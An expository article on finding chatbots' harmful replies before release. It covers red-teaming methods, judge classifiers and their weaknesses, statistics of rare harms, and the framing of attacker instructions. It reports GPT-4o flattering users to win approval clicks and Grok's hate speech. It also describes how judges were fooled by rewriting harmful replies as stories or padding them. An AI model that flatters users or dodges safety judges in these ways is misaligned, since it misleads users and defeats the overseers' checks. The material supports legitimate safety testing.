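# Finding a chatbot's harmful replies before release with imitation, adversarial learning and inverse reinforcement learning

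## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which are statistical models that assign a probability to each word that could come next in a text. The program picks a next word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Nobody writes the replies in advance, so before releasing a chatbot to the public, a developer can test it but can't read through a list of its possible replies.

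Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. The system being tested is called the target model. Testers define harm before they start, and a reply is harmful if it fits that definition. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, decides whether each reply is harmful.

Researchers have proposed three families of machine-learning methods for finding a chatbot's harmful replies before release: imitation learning, adversarial learning and inverse reinforcement learning. All three were developed for other problems, and it is an open question how well they work for chatbots.

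### How a chatbot comes to say something nobody designed

A chatbot goes through several stages of training, and each can introduce faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on ideal replies written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model replies to prompts (the messages it is given to answer). OpenAI scores these replies using a set of reward signals and trains the model to make highly rated replies more likely.

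Some faults come from the text a chatbot is first trained on, much of which is from the internet. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a research chatbot built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The chatbot recited discriminatory jokes from its training data, insulted users, and gave out real people's phone numbers as its own contact details.

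Other faults come from the rewards. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

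A chatbot's written instructions can also lead it to produce harmful replies. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and appeared to praise Hitler (Associated Press, *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler*, 2025). xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one piece at a time to see what changes, and traced the behaviour to a few lines in Grok's standing instructions, according to its later explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025). These included instructions to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering and to reply "just like a human", which led it to add more hate speech to threads that already contained it. This is xAI's diagnosis of its own product, but it fits the pattern of the posts and Musk's complaint at the time that Grok had been too eager to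 please.

Sometimes no one in particular is to blame for a harmful reply. In September 2026 a client of Libra Internet Bank in Romania told the bank's assistant, Lia, that he was wasting his time with it. Știrile ProTV's *Chatbot-ul unei bănci din România i-a spus unui client „idiotule”* reports that Lia replied that it wanted him to talk to a human, called him an idiot, and said it was transferring him to a colleague. Antena 3's *Asistentul AI al unei bănci din România l-a făcut "idiot"* quotes the bank as saying that such systems can copy language they have encountered, and that prohibitions can fail because the systems work statistically, not deterministically. The statement was a public apology, not a technical investigation, but its point about statistical behavior is correct. A language model assigns some probability to a great many continuations, and an instruction not to insult people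 lowers the probability of an insult but doesn't necessarily bring it to zero.

Discovering a chatbot's harmful replies only after release is damaging. Microsoft had to take down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. xAI deleted posts by its chatbot Grok, but screenshots were already circulating, and within a day a Turkish court had ordered a ban.

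Testing a chatbot before release doesn't always keep its faults from reaching users. OpenAI tested its GPT‑4o update, which scored well on prepared test sets and pleased the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so the testers had only an impression to set against the good scores. OpenAI released the update and has since called that the wrong decision. A fixed list of tests covers only the faults somebody has thought of, so the episode is a strong argument for methods that learn from data what to look at. It doesn't show whether the three families can find the faults that such a list misses.

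Companies sometimes hold back a model when they have doubts about it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026 with a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The concern was more about actions the model might take without authorisation than about what it might say.

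### A conversation as a series of decisions

The three families all describe behaviour in terms taken from reinforcement learning. An agent in some state chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. This formal description is called a Markov decision process. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains how text generation fits it.

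The state is the text so far. The action is the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The new state is simply the old text with the new token on the end:

s′ = [s, a]

In the paper's example, the state is "The color of the sky". The model chooses the token "is", and the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then chooses "blue". The process stops when the model chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit. Starting states are the prompts that users send, and some are much more common than others.

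The rule that does the choosing is the policy, written π. For each state s it gives every possible action a a probability, π(a | s), which reads "the probability of a, given s". The chatbot is the policy. Writing x for the conversation up to the user's latest message and y for a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

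π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This allows a coarser description, in which each action is a complete reply. *Limitation Learning* (Kasmanoff and Zalkikar, 2025), a small study that proposed adversarial imitation as a way to catch harmful replies before release, works with whole utterances. The coarser description suits a tester because people judge replies, not tokens. However, it makes the next state uncertain, since that state depends on what the user writes back, whereas within a reply the chosen token fully determines the next state.

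Developers can also change the policy without further training. Many chatbots discard the least likely tokens before choosing one. At each step, the DeepMind chatbot that Perez and colleagues tested sampled only from the most likely tokens, using just enough of them to make up 80 percent of the probability. This prevents harmful replies that need a very unlikely token, but not those that consist of ordinary words in an ordinary order.

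The remaining component is the reward, a number r(s, a) that measures how good an action is in a state. The rules of chess and Go supply the reward by defining who wins, but conversation has no such rules. Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process with its reward function missing, and say that developers have to build one from data. The thumbs-up signal in GPT‑4o was one such reward, and its failure shows that a model trained on a stand-in for quality becomes good at whatever the stand-in measures.

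### Three families of methods

Imitation learning does not use a reward. It learns a policy from demonstrations, which for a chatbot are recorded conversations, and aims to behave as the people in them did. In the late 1980s, a self-driving system called ALVINN learned to steer by mimicking human drivers, since good driving is much easier to show than to write down as a formula. A helpful answer is also easier to show than to define, and OpenAI's training on ideal replies is imitation in this sense. Imitation matters for finding harm because it does not separate good behavior from bad. If the people in the recorded conversations were sometimes rude, a faithful imitator will sometimes be rude too.

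Adversarial learning trains two models against each other. The generator, here the policy, writes replies. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a reply and its conversation and returns D, the probability that a human wrote the reply. Training pushes the discriminator to tell human replies from the policy's and pushes the policy to write replies with a high D, so each model's task gets harder as the other improves. When the human replies come from demonstrations, this is also a kind of imitation learning, called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), so the two families overlap. The trained discriminator can score any reply, but this score measures how human the reply looks, not how acceptable it is.

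Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. For example, if the support staff in a set of recordings nearly always apologise before they ask for an account number, a reward function that scores apologies highly would explain the habit. Sun and van der Schaar treat imitation learning and IRL as two ways to match an expert's behaviour, but imitation learning produces only a policy, while IRL also produces a learned reward. Testers can use that reward to score replies that appear in no recording and look for bad ones with high scores.

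### What "adversarial" refers to

The word has three uses in this literature, and a reader who mixes them up will expect the wrong things from a method.

Adversarial learning trains a policy to produce replies that look human and a discriminator to distinguish them from real human replies. "Adversarial" refers to this competition, not to attacks on a chatbot. Harmfulness affects the training only if the human and machine replies happen to differ in how harmful they are.

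An attacker is a model trained or prompted to write messages that draw harmful replies out of the target model, and a judge scores those replies. Perez and colleagues built such attackers and required their messages to be well-formed natural language. Earlier searches had often turned up strings of characters that made a model fail but that no customer would type, and we learn little from such strings about where and why a chatbot goes wrong.

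Developers can also pay people to provoke harmful replies. Perez and colleagues compared their automated attackers with questions from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid testers had tried to draw offensive replies from chatbots. Human testers bring ingenuity, but their time costs money, which limits the number and variety of failures they find. Their work can also support automated testing. The classifier that judged replies in that study had learned what counts as offensive from the paid testers' conversations.

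### Two places to look

It takes a prompt and a reply to make a failure, and testers can search on either side.

One option is to hold the prompt fixed and look for the replies the policy might give to it, including improbable ones. This search would have helped with the bank's chatbot, which answered a client's complaint with a reply that was presumably rare. Sending the same message once or twice would probably have produced something polite.

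The other option is to search for prompts that make a harmful reply likely. Finding Grok's failures mostly requires this kind of search. By xAI's account, they depended on what was in the thread, so a tester could have run a set of innocent questions many times and seen nothing wrong. Perez and colleagues caution that if no test prompt draws a harmful reply, the tester has evidence of low risk only for prompts like those tested.

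Imitation, adversarial learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) mainly model how people or machines reply to a given message, while attackers search for prompts that produce harmful replies. A tester who uses only one of these two approaches can miss a fault that would be easy to find with the other.

### Four replies to one prompt

A real chatbot chooses among far more replies than anyone could write down, which makes it hard to see what a method is doing. We can follow an invented example with four replies by hand. A customer writes to a company's support chat: "This is the third time I've asked. Where is my refund?" Human staff and a chatbot each answer this message, and recordings of the staff's answers are the demonstrations. The probabilities in each column cover every reply that occurs.

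| Reply | Wording | Human staff | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | "I'm sorry. I'll check the payment now and tell you the date." | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Curt | "Refunds take ten days." | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Insult | "Learn to read, idiot." | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Nonsense | "Refund the of Tuesday is is." | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the harm definition is a ban on abusing customers, the insult is the only harmful reply of the four. The curt reply is poor service and the nonsense reply is a malfunction, but neither abuses anybody. The staff, whose conversations serve as the model of good behaviour, insult nearly one customer in ten. The chatbot insults customers less often than the staff do but is curt more often.

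## Deciding what counts as harmful and how to count it

In the refund example, the insult was the only harmful reply because the definition covered only abuse of customers. Suppose the definition also covers false statements about a customer's money, and refunds at this company take thirty days. Then "Refunds take ten days" is harmful too. The chatbot gives that reply 44 percent of the time, so its rate of harmful replies rises from 5 percent to 49 percent, although the chatbot has not changed.

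Researchers define harm very differently. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked people whether a message would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". This question covers many kinds of offence without listing them, but it leaves borderline cases to each reader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges, let people mark a reply as harmful for going along with a harmful request even if its instructions would have failed. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for judges, counts a reply as harmless if it agrees to help but contains nothing useful. A reply that opens with "Sure, here's how" and continues with rubbish could therefore be classified differently under these last two definitions.

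Defining harm also requires deciding whether the judge looks at the reply alone or at the whole conversation. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which seems harmless on its own but is harmful as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?"

### Judges that learn from people trying to fool them

The oldest way to build a judge is to have people label messages and train a classifier on the labels. Dinan and colleagues began like this, with about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had already labelled for personal attacks. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 83 on comments it hadn't seen. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags:

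F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high, and here it runs from 0 to 100.

The team then paid people to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries for each point. The average score was 4.56, so the classifier's good result on Wikipedia comments had barely predicted how it would do against people trying to fool it. The team collected 1,000 of these messages, added about 800 to the training data and held back the rest for tuning and testing. They then retrained the classifier and had the workers try again. From then on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. The average score fell to 2.56 in the second round and 1.6 in the third.

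More training data of any kind might have helped, so the team asked workers for another 3,000 offensive messages, this time with no classifier to beat, and used them in the same way to train a second series of classifiers. On held-out messages from the three adversarial rounds, the final classifier in this second series had an F1 of 41.8, compared with 67.6 for the one trained on adversarial messages. Of the messages written with no classifier to beat, 18 percent contained a listed obscenity, compared with 1 to 3 percent of the messages that got past a classifier. The messages that got past a classifier relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

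Hardening the classifier made it raise more false alarms on ordinary comments. On the original Wikipedia test, its recall rose from 82 to 86 percent, but its precision fell from 85 to 71 percent. Workers who continued an existing dialogue also beat it more often than in the third round, with an average score of 2.89, because they could use the earlier messages to suggest something offensive without stating it. After another round of training, a classifier that read the preceding dialogue reached an F1 of 66.4 on such messages, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the last message.

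People wrote all of those messages, but a tester has to judge what a chatbot writes. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had paid workers attack chatbots instead of a classifier. The workers held 14-turn conversations with several chatbots, tried to goad them into unsafe replies, and labelled each reply as it came. They also guessed how much of the population would call it unsafe: almost nobody, under a tenth, under half, or more than half. Three other people checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which Perez and colleagues later used, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40 percent of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of the offensive ones.

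A classifier trained on this data reached an F1 of 80.8 on test conversations from the same collection, while the best of the team's other classifiers reached 61.5. Part of the gap arose because only the new classifier had been trained on conversations of this kind. A version given single messages without their context still scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from the adversarial collection rather than the context.

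Xu and colleagues also used their classifiers as filters. When a classifier flagged a reply, the chatbot changed the subject instead. People then rated the results on 180 hostile conversations. They found the chatbot's replies acceptable 55 percent of the time without a filter, 87.2 percent with a classifier that hadn't seen the new data, and 94.4 percent with the new classifier. These ratings are better evidence than the F1 scores because they come from people.

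### Judges that learn from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the worse of two replies than to decide whether a single reply counts as harmful. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used such choices to build a judge of harmfulness. They had 324 crowdworkers try to make chatbots misbehave. After each message, a worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Showing two replies also gave the worker two chances per message to catch something bad. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

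The usual way to learn from such choices is to train a model that gives each reply a score, here written s, with higher scores for less harmful replies. The scores of replies A and B determine how likely people are to pick B as the more harmful:

P(B is picked) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that people choose A over B is 50 percent. If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability is 88 percent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

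The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its result. The scores therefore rank replies but do not set a point at which a reply becomes harmful. To count harmful replies, a tester has to choose a cut-off, which requires replies that people have labelled against a definition of harm.

Those labels are only somewhat reliable. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the project's 38,961 attacks and rated how successful each had been. The team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale with the attacker's own rating included, and at best 0.55, when the team reduced the ratings to yes or no and left the attacker out. When people agree only this much, their labels allow only a rough check of a judge's accuracy. The team was also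 unsure whether the workers, who asked for things like bomb-making instructions, knew enough to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

### Language models as judges

Testers now mostly use a language model as the judge. They give it the conversation and the definition of harm and ask for a verdict or a score. Some developers train a language model specifically for judging.

Using a language model as the judge can work well. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged replies from five models by other developers, in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. A person labelled 185 of the replies without seeing Claude's verdicts. Their agreement on whether a reply gave useful help with something harmful was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a version of the same measure for two raters. This is much closer than the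 agreement Ganguli and colleagues found among people, though the question was narrower.

Other judges have done worse, and their performance has been uneven. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four specialised judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. They then had another language model rewrite the replies as stories. A person relabelled the rewritten replies and agreed with every original label, so a good judge's error rates should not have changed.

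| Judge | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |

With 50 replies in each class, a single reply moves a figure by 2 points, so small differences mean little. The jump from 12 to 36 percent represents twelve more harmful replies missed because of a change in style. Padding had an even worse effect on WildGuard, initially the most accurate of the four, which missed every harmful reply when Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the end.

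*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that superficial features unrelated to safety sway language-model judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent. This matters for a customer-service chatbot because it apologises often.

Judges also detect some kinds of harm better than others. In *HarmMetric Eval*, prompted judges were good at telling refusals from unsafe replies. But one judge gave replies that offered only empty agreement an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though its instructions said to treat them as harmless. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence and generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A bank could probably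 trust such a judge to catch its assistant insulting a client, but should be more careful about trusting it to catch bad advice on a loan.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results for automated judges. It tested four, including the HarmBench classifier and LLaMA Guard 3, on replies that various attacks had drawn from four open models. Measured against 6,642 human labels, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. But people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result is therefore closer to a second judge's accuracy on replies that a first judge has flagged, and is not an estimate of accuracy on everyday replies. This is a serious concern for testers who plan to check one judge's flags with another.

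### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if harmful replies are rare enough. Take 100,000 replies of which 0.1 percent are harmful, and a judge that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. (These are invented figures, and generous ones compared with the table above.)

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
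| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 flags, 90 are right, which is 8 percent. The judge makes few mistakes per harmless reply, but there are 999 harmless replies for every harmful one. In general, if h is the share of replies that are harmful, c the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f the share of harmless replies that it flags, then

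precision = h·c / (h·c + (1 − h)·f)

With WildGuard's first two figures from the table, c = 0.98 and f = 0.12, the judge would flag about 12,000 of the 100,000 replies, of which 98, fewer than one in a hundred, would be harmful. Its false-alarm rate on a company's ordinary chats might well be lower, because Eiras and colleagues took their examples from collections of attacks on chatbots. A tester would have to measure the rate on such ordinary chats.

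Something like this happened in practice with StrongREJECT. By the counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, so nearly four in five flags were false alarms. (The paper reverses the two percentages, but it also says that low harm ratings were the most common, which supports the counts.) One of the attacks tried up to 10,000 times per request, giving a judge many chances to be wrong.

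A judge with 8 percent precision is still useful. Reading 1,089 replies is a few days' work for one person, and 100,000 is not. The danger is in reporting the flags as if they were harmful replies, because 1,089 flags suggest a rate of harm eleven times too high. If the tester knows c and f, there is a correction:

h = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

With the figures above, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which matches the true rate of 0.1 percent. The estimate depends heavily on f. If the tester believes f is 0.9 percent when it is 1 percent, the estimate is 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate. If the tester believes f is 1.1 percent, the estimate is below zero. For rare harms, it is safer to have people read the flagged replies.

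The ten harmful replies that the judge passed are among 98,911 passed replies, so a person reading those at random would go through nearly 10,000 on average for each harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave up on labelling passed replies for this reason. Testers therefore usually know much more about a judge's false alarms than about its misses.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 replies, people read all of them, and none is harmful. The true rate could still be above zero. If each reply is harmful with probability h, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 is (1 − h)^3000. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives h ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would turn up less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 0.1 percent the 95 percent upper bound, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples.

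A chatbot that sends a million replies a day could therefore pass this test and still send about 1,000 harmful replies daily. To lower the bound to one a day, the tester would need three million samples with no harmful replies. If an automated judge that misses 10 percent of harmful replies replaces the human readers, the bound from 3,000 samples rises to about 0.11 percent.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, which 3,000 replies from 30 long conversations are not, because a conversation that has turned nasty tends to stay nasty. It also assumes that the prompts are representative of what users would send, as they might be if the tester drew them at random from the logs of a trial release. If the developers make up a list of questions instead, the bound applies only to those questions, in the proportions in which they appear on the list.

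Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from small tests by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. In the refund example, the customer's message has an elicitation probability of 0.05 for an insult. A tester would most likely see no insult after sending it once, but could estimate the probability by sending it several hundred times. The team measured this probability for every prompt in a test set and used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

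The forecast relies on the highest elicitation probability rising in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.001, or 10^−3, and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01, or 10^−2. The tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the size of the exponent by a third. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same, giving exponents of about −1.33 and then −0.89. So the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of roughly 0.05, and the worst of 100,000 roughly 0.13. In the paper's notation, the method converts each probability p to a score −log(−log p), then fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are.

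Most of the tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When the misuse tests used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of set sizes, they were that close 72 percent of the time. Forecasting too low is the dangerous mistake, because it falsely reassures the developer. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

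These numbers warrant caution. A factor of ten either way is a wide margin, and no forecast went more than about a thousand times beyond the size of the test set. In most experiments, the team computed the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which takes far less work than sampling replies. A smaller experiment sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts still worked well, but the team detected harm by looking for a keyword. If they had used a judge that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless replies, every prompt would have appeared to have an elicitation probability of at least about 1 percent, hiding the small probabilities that the method needs.

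Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful reply when users send many prompts. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities, it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 prompts each have an independent 0.0001 probability of drawing a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply is 63 percent. A chatbot can therefore be likely to produce a harmful reply even if no single prompt would look worrying in a test.

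### When an attacker chooses the prompts

Both the bound and the forecast assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones. Attackers break this assumption. Suppose one prompt in a million draws a harmful reply every time. A test with 3,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the 0.1 percent bound will be correct for ordinary users. But if somebody posts the prompt online and thousands of people try it, the bound no longer applies to the prompts the chatbot receives.

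Testers therefore recruit their own attackers, and what these attackers find depends partly on their instructions. Xu and colleagues noticed that their paid workers at first tended to swear at the chatbot, and gave them new instructions that suggested asking open questions on sensitive topics instead. The workers then wrote fewer offensive messages, while the chatbots wrote more. The odds that a reply was unsafe roughly doubled by the workers' own ratings, but rose by about a fifth by the ratings of people who checked the conversations afterwards.

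Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied the question on a larger scale. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from no description of harm to detailed lists of categories. They then took five real sets of instructions, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model acting as the attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five target models. After removing failed runs, the team had another language model judge the remaining 20,812 replies.

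| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / exactly | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages hide some large differences. On GLM‑5.2, the strongest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general and 5.3 percent when they asked for steps to make the poison ricin. The exact instructions seem to have led the attacker to make the kind of request the target resisted best. For psychological harm, exact instructions worked better than broad ones when the results for all five targets were combined.

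The study is stronger evidence that instructions matter than that any particular instructions are best. Its attackers were language models, and people might respond differently. The team controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so something else about those texts could explain the effects of examples and definitions. The statistical evidence for the effect of definitions is the weakest of the four (p = 0.042). One judge scored everything, and most of the gaps are only a few percentage points. The judge's false-alarm rate could shift by that much if different instructions led to replies in different styles. Feffer and colleagues did find the same main patterns with a stronger model as the attacker.

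If the result on definitions holds up, a developer might do best to give the full definition to the judge and only examples to the attackers. Either way, a low count of harmful replies from an attack depends partly on the instructions, so nobody can interpret the count without reading them.

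## Imitation by copying recorded conversations

Recordings of real conversations offer a tester something that instructions to attackers can't: messages and replies that people wrote without anyone asking them to misbehave. Imitation learning turns such recordings into a policy. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which adjusts the policy until the recorded replies are as probable as possible. If the recordings consist of pairs of a conversation x and the reply y that followed it, training minimises the loss

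L(π) = −(average of log π(y | x) over the recorded pairs)

Since a reply's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training on one reply is therefore a series of predictions. For "Refunds take ten days", the model gets the customer's message and predicts the first word. It then gets the message plus "Refunds" and predicts the second, and so on. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm changes the model slightly to make the recorded words more probable, whether or not they were good words to use.

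In the refund example, we can calculate the loss of three policies on the staff's recorded replies. The polite copy matches the staff except that it almost never insults anyone, giving the helpful reply instead.

| Policy | Probability of the insult | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the staff | 9% | 0.93 |
| The company's chatbot | 5% | 0.98 |
| Polite copy | 0.1% | 1.25 |

The exact copy has the lowest possible loss. The polite copy does worst because 9 percent of the recorded replies are insults and it gives them almost no probability. If it gave them none, its loss would be infinite. Behavioural cloning therefore pushes the policy towards repeating the staff's insults at the same rate as the staff.

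*Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018) notes that chatbots trained to copy recorded conversations often favour dull replies such as "I don't know". Researchers sometimes call these replies "safe", meaning noncommittal rather than harmless. A tester who relies on such a copy may underestimate how often the people in the recordings were rude.

### Why errors compound

During training, the model makes every prediction from words that a person wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own words, and one odd choice can lead to text unlike anything in the recordings. This also happens between turns. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning* that a small difference in one utterance can greatly change the ones that follow, so the copy's conversations gradually stop resembling its training data, a problem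 called covariate shift. They cite Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result that a copy's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of turns.

The square comes from a pessimistic but simple calculation. Suppose the copy has a small probability ε of going wrong at each turn while the conversation still looks like the recordings, and that once it has gone wrong, all its later replies are wrong too. In a conversation of T turns, going wrong at the first turn spoils T replies, going wrong at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad replies is roughly

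ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

With ε at 1 percent, that is about 0.55 bad replies in 10 turns and 2.1 in 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad replies. A copy that recovered immediately from each mistake would produce 0.1 in 10 turns and 0.2 in 20.

Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by also training their model on how each recorded action led to the next state. On conversations in which one person recommends films to another, the model predicted the human's next action with a score of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for plain behavioural cloning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a larger collection, the scores were 0.94 and 0.91. But these tests only measured how well the model predicted the next action in recorded conversations, and don't directly measure how fast errors build up when a model continues from its own replies.

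Compounding errors affect a search for harmful replies in two ways. A copy that has drifted far from its recordings may produce nonsense, which wastes the tester's time. It may also insult a customer and then continue a conversation that contains an insult. In the recordings, such conversations had usually already become unpleasant, so a good copy would probably stay unpleasant.

### Test settings can hide inherited harm

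If an exact copy of the staff talks to a customer for ten independent turns, each with a 9 percent risk of an insult, the probability of at least one insult is

1 − 0.91^10 = 0.61

or 61 percent. If insults cluster in conversations that have gone sour, fewer conversations will contain one, but those that do will contain several.

Whether a tester finds any harmful replies depends on how the program chooses among the possible replies. A common test setting always takes the most probable one, which makes results repeatable. Here that is the helpful reply, at 60 percent, so the tester would never see an insult, however many times they ran the test. Another setting, the temperature τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 make likely replies more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

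| Setting | Insults per reply | At least one insult in ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities as learned (temperature 1) | 9% | 61% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.6% | 38% |
| Only the likeliest replies that make up 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the most probable reply | 0% | 0% |

Real chatbots apply these settings to tokens, not to whole replies, so the exact figures are illustrative. But all four rows describe the same policy. If a developer tests with the last setting and releases with the first, the tests will find no insults, but the released chatbot will insult people.

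The remedy is to test with the released chatbot's settings and send each prompt many times. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, set the temperature to 0.7 and collected 2,000 replies from each of five models in each of two areas of harm. Ten replies per prompt would be far too few for rare harms. Even the insult that the copy produces 9 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of not appearing in ten replies.

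Behavioural cloning is more useful to a tester when it copies the users' side of the conversation rather than the replies. A copy of the staff is a poor guide to the chatbot that the company means to release, because the two behave differently. Sampling the chatbot is simpler than copying its replies. If the worry is that a future chatbot will pick up abuse from the recordings, a judge can read them directly.

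### Models trained to play the user

If a chatbot misbehaves only in the fourth or fifth turn, a tester has to talk to it for that long to find the problem. To avoid paying human testers, developers often tell an ordinary assistant model to act as a user. But developers have trained assistants to be clear, thorough and cooperative, and users are often none of these.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model on the users' half of conversations. They took 384,336 English conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public from the WildChat collection and used nearly 344,000 of them for training. For each one, GPT‑4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out the details. The model learned to predict each user message from the summary and the conversation so far, using the usual behavioural cloning loss. It also learned to produce a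 special token where the real user had stopped replying. The team calls the resulting model, UserLM-8b, a user language model.

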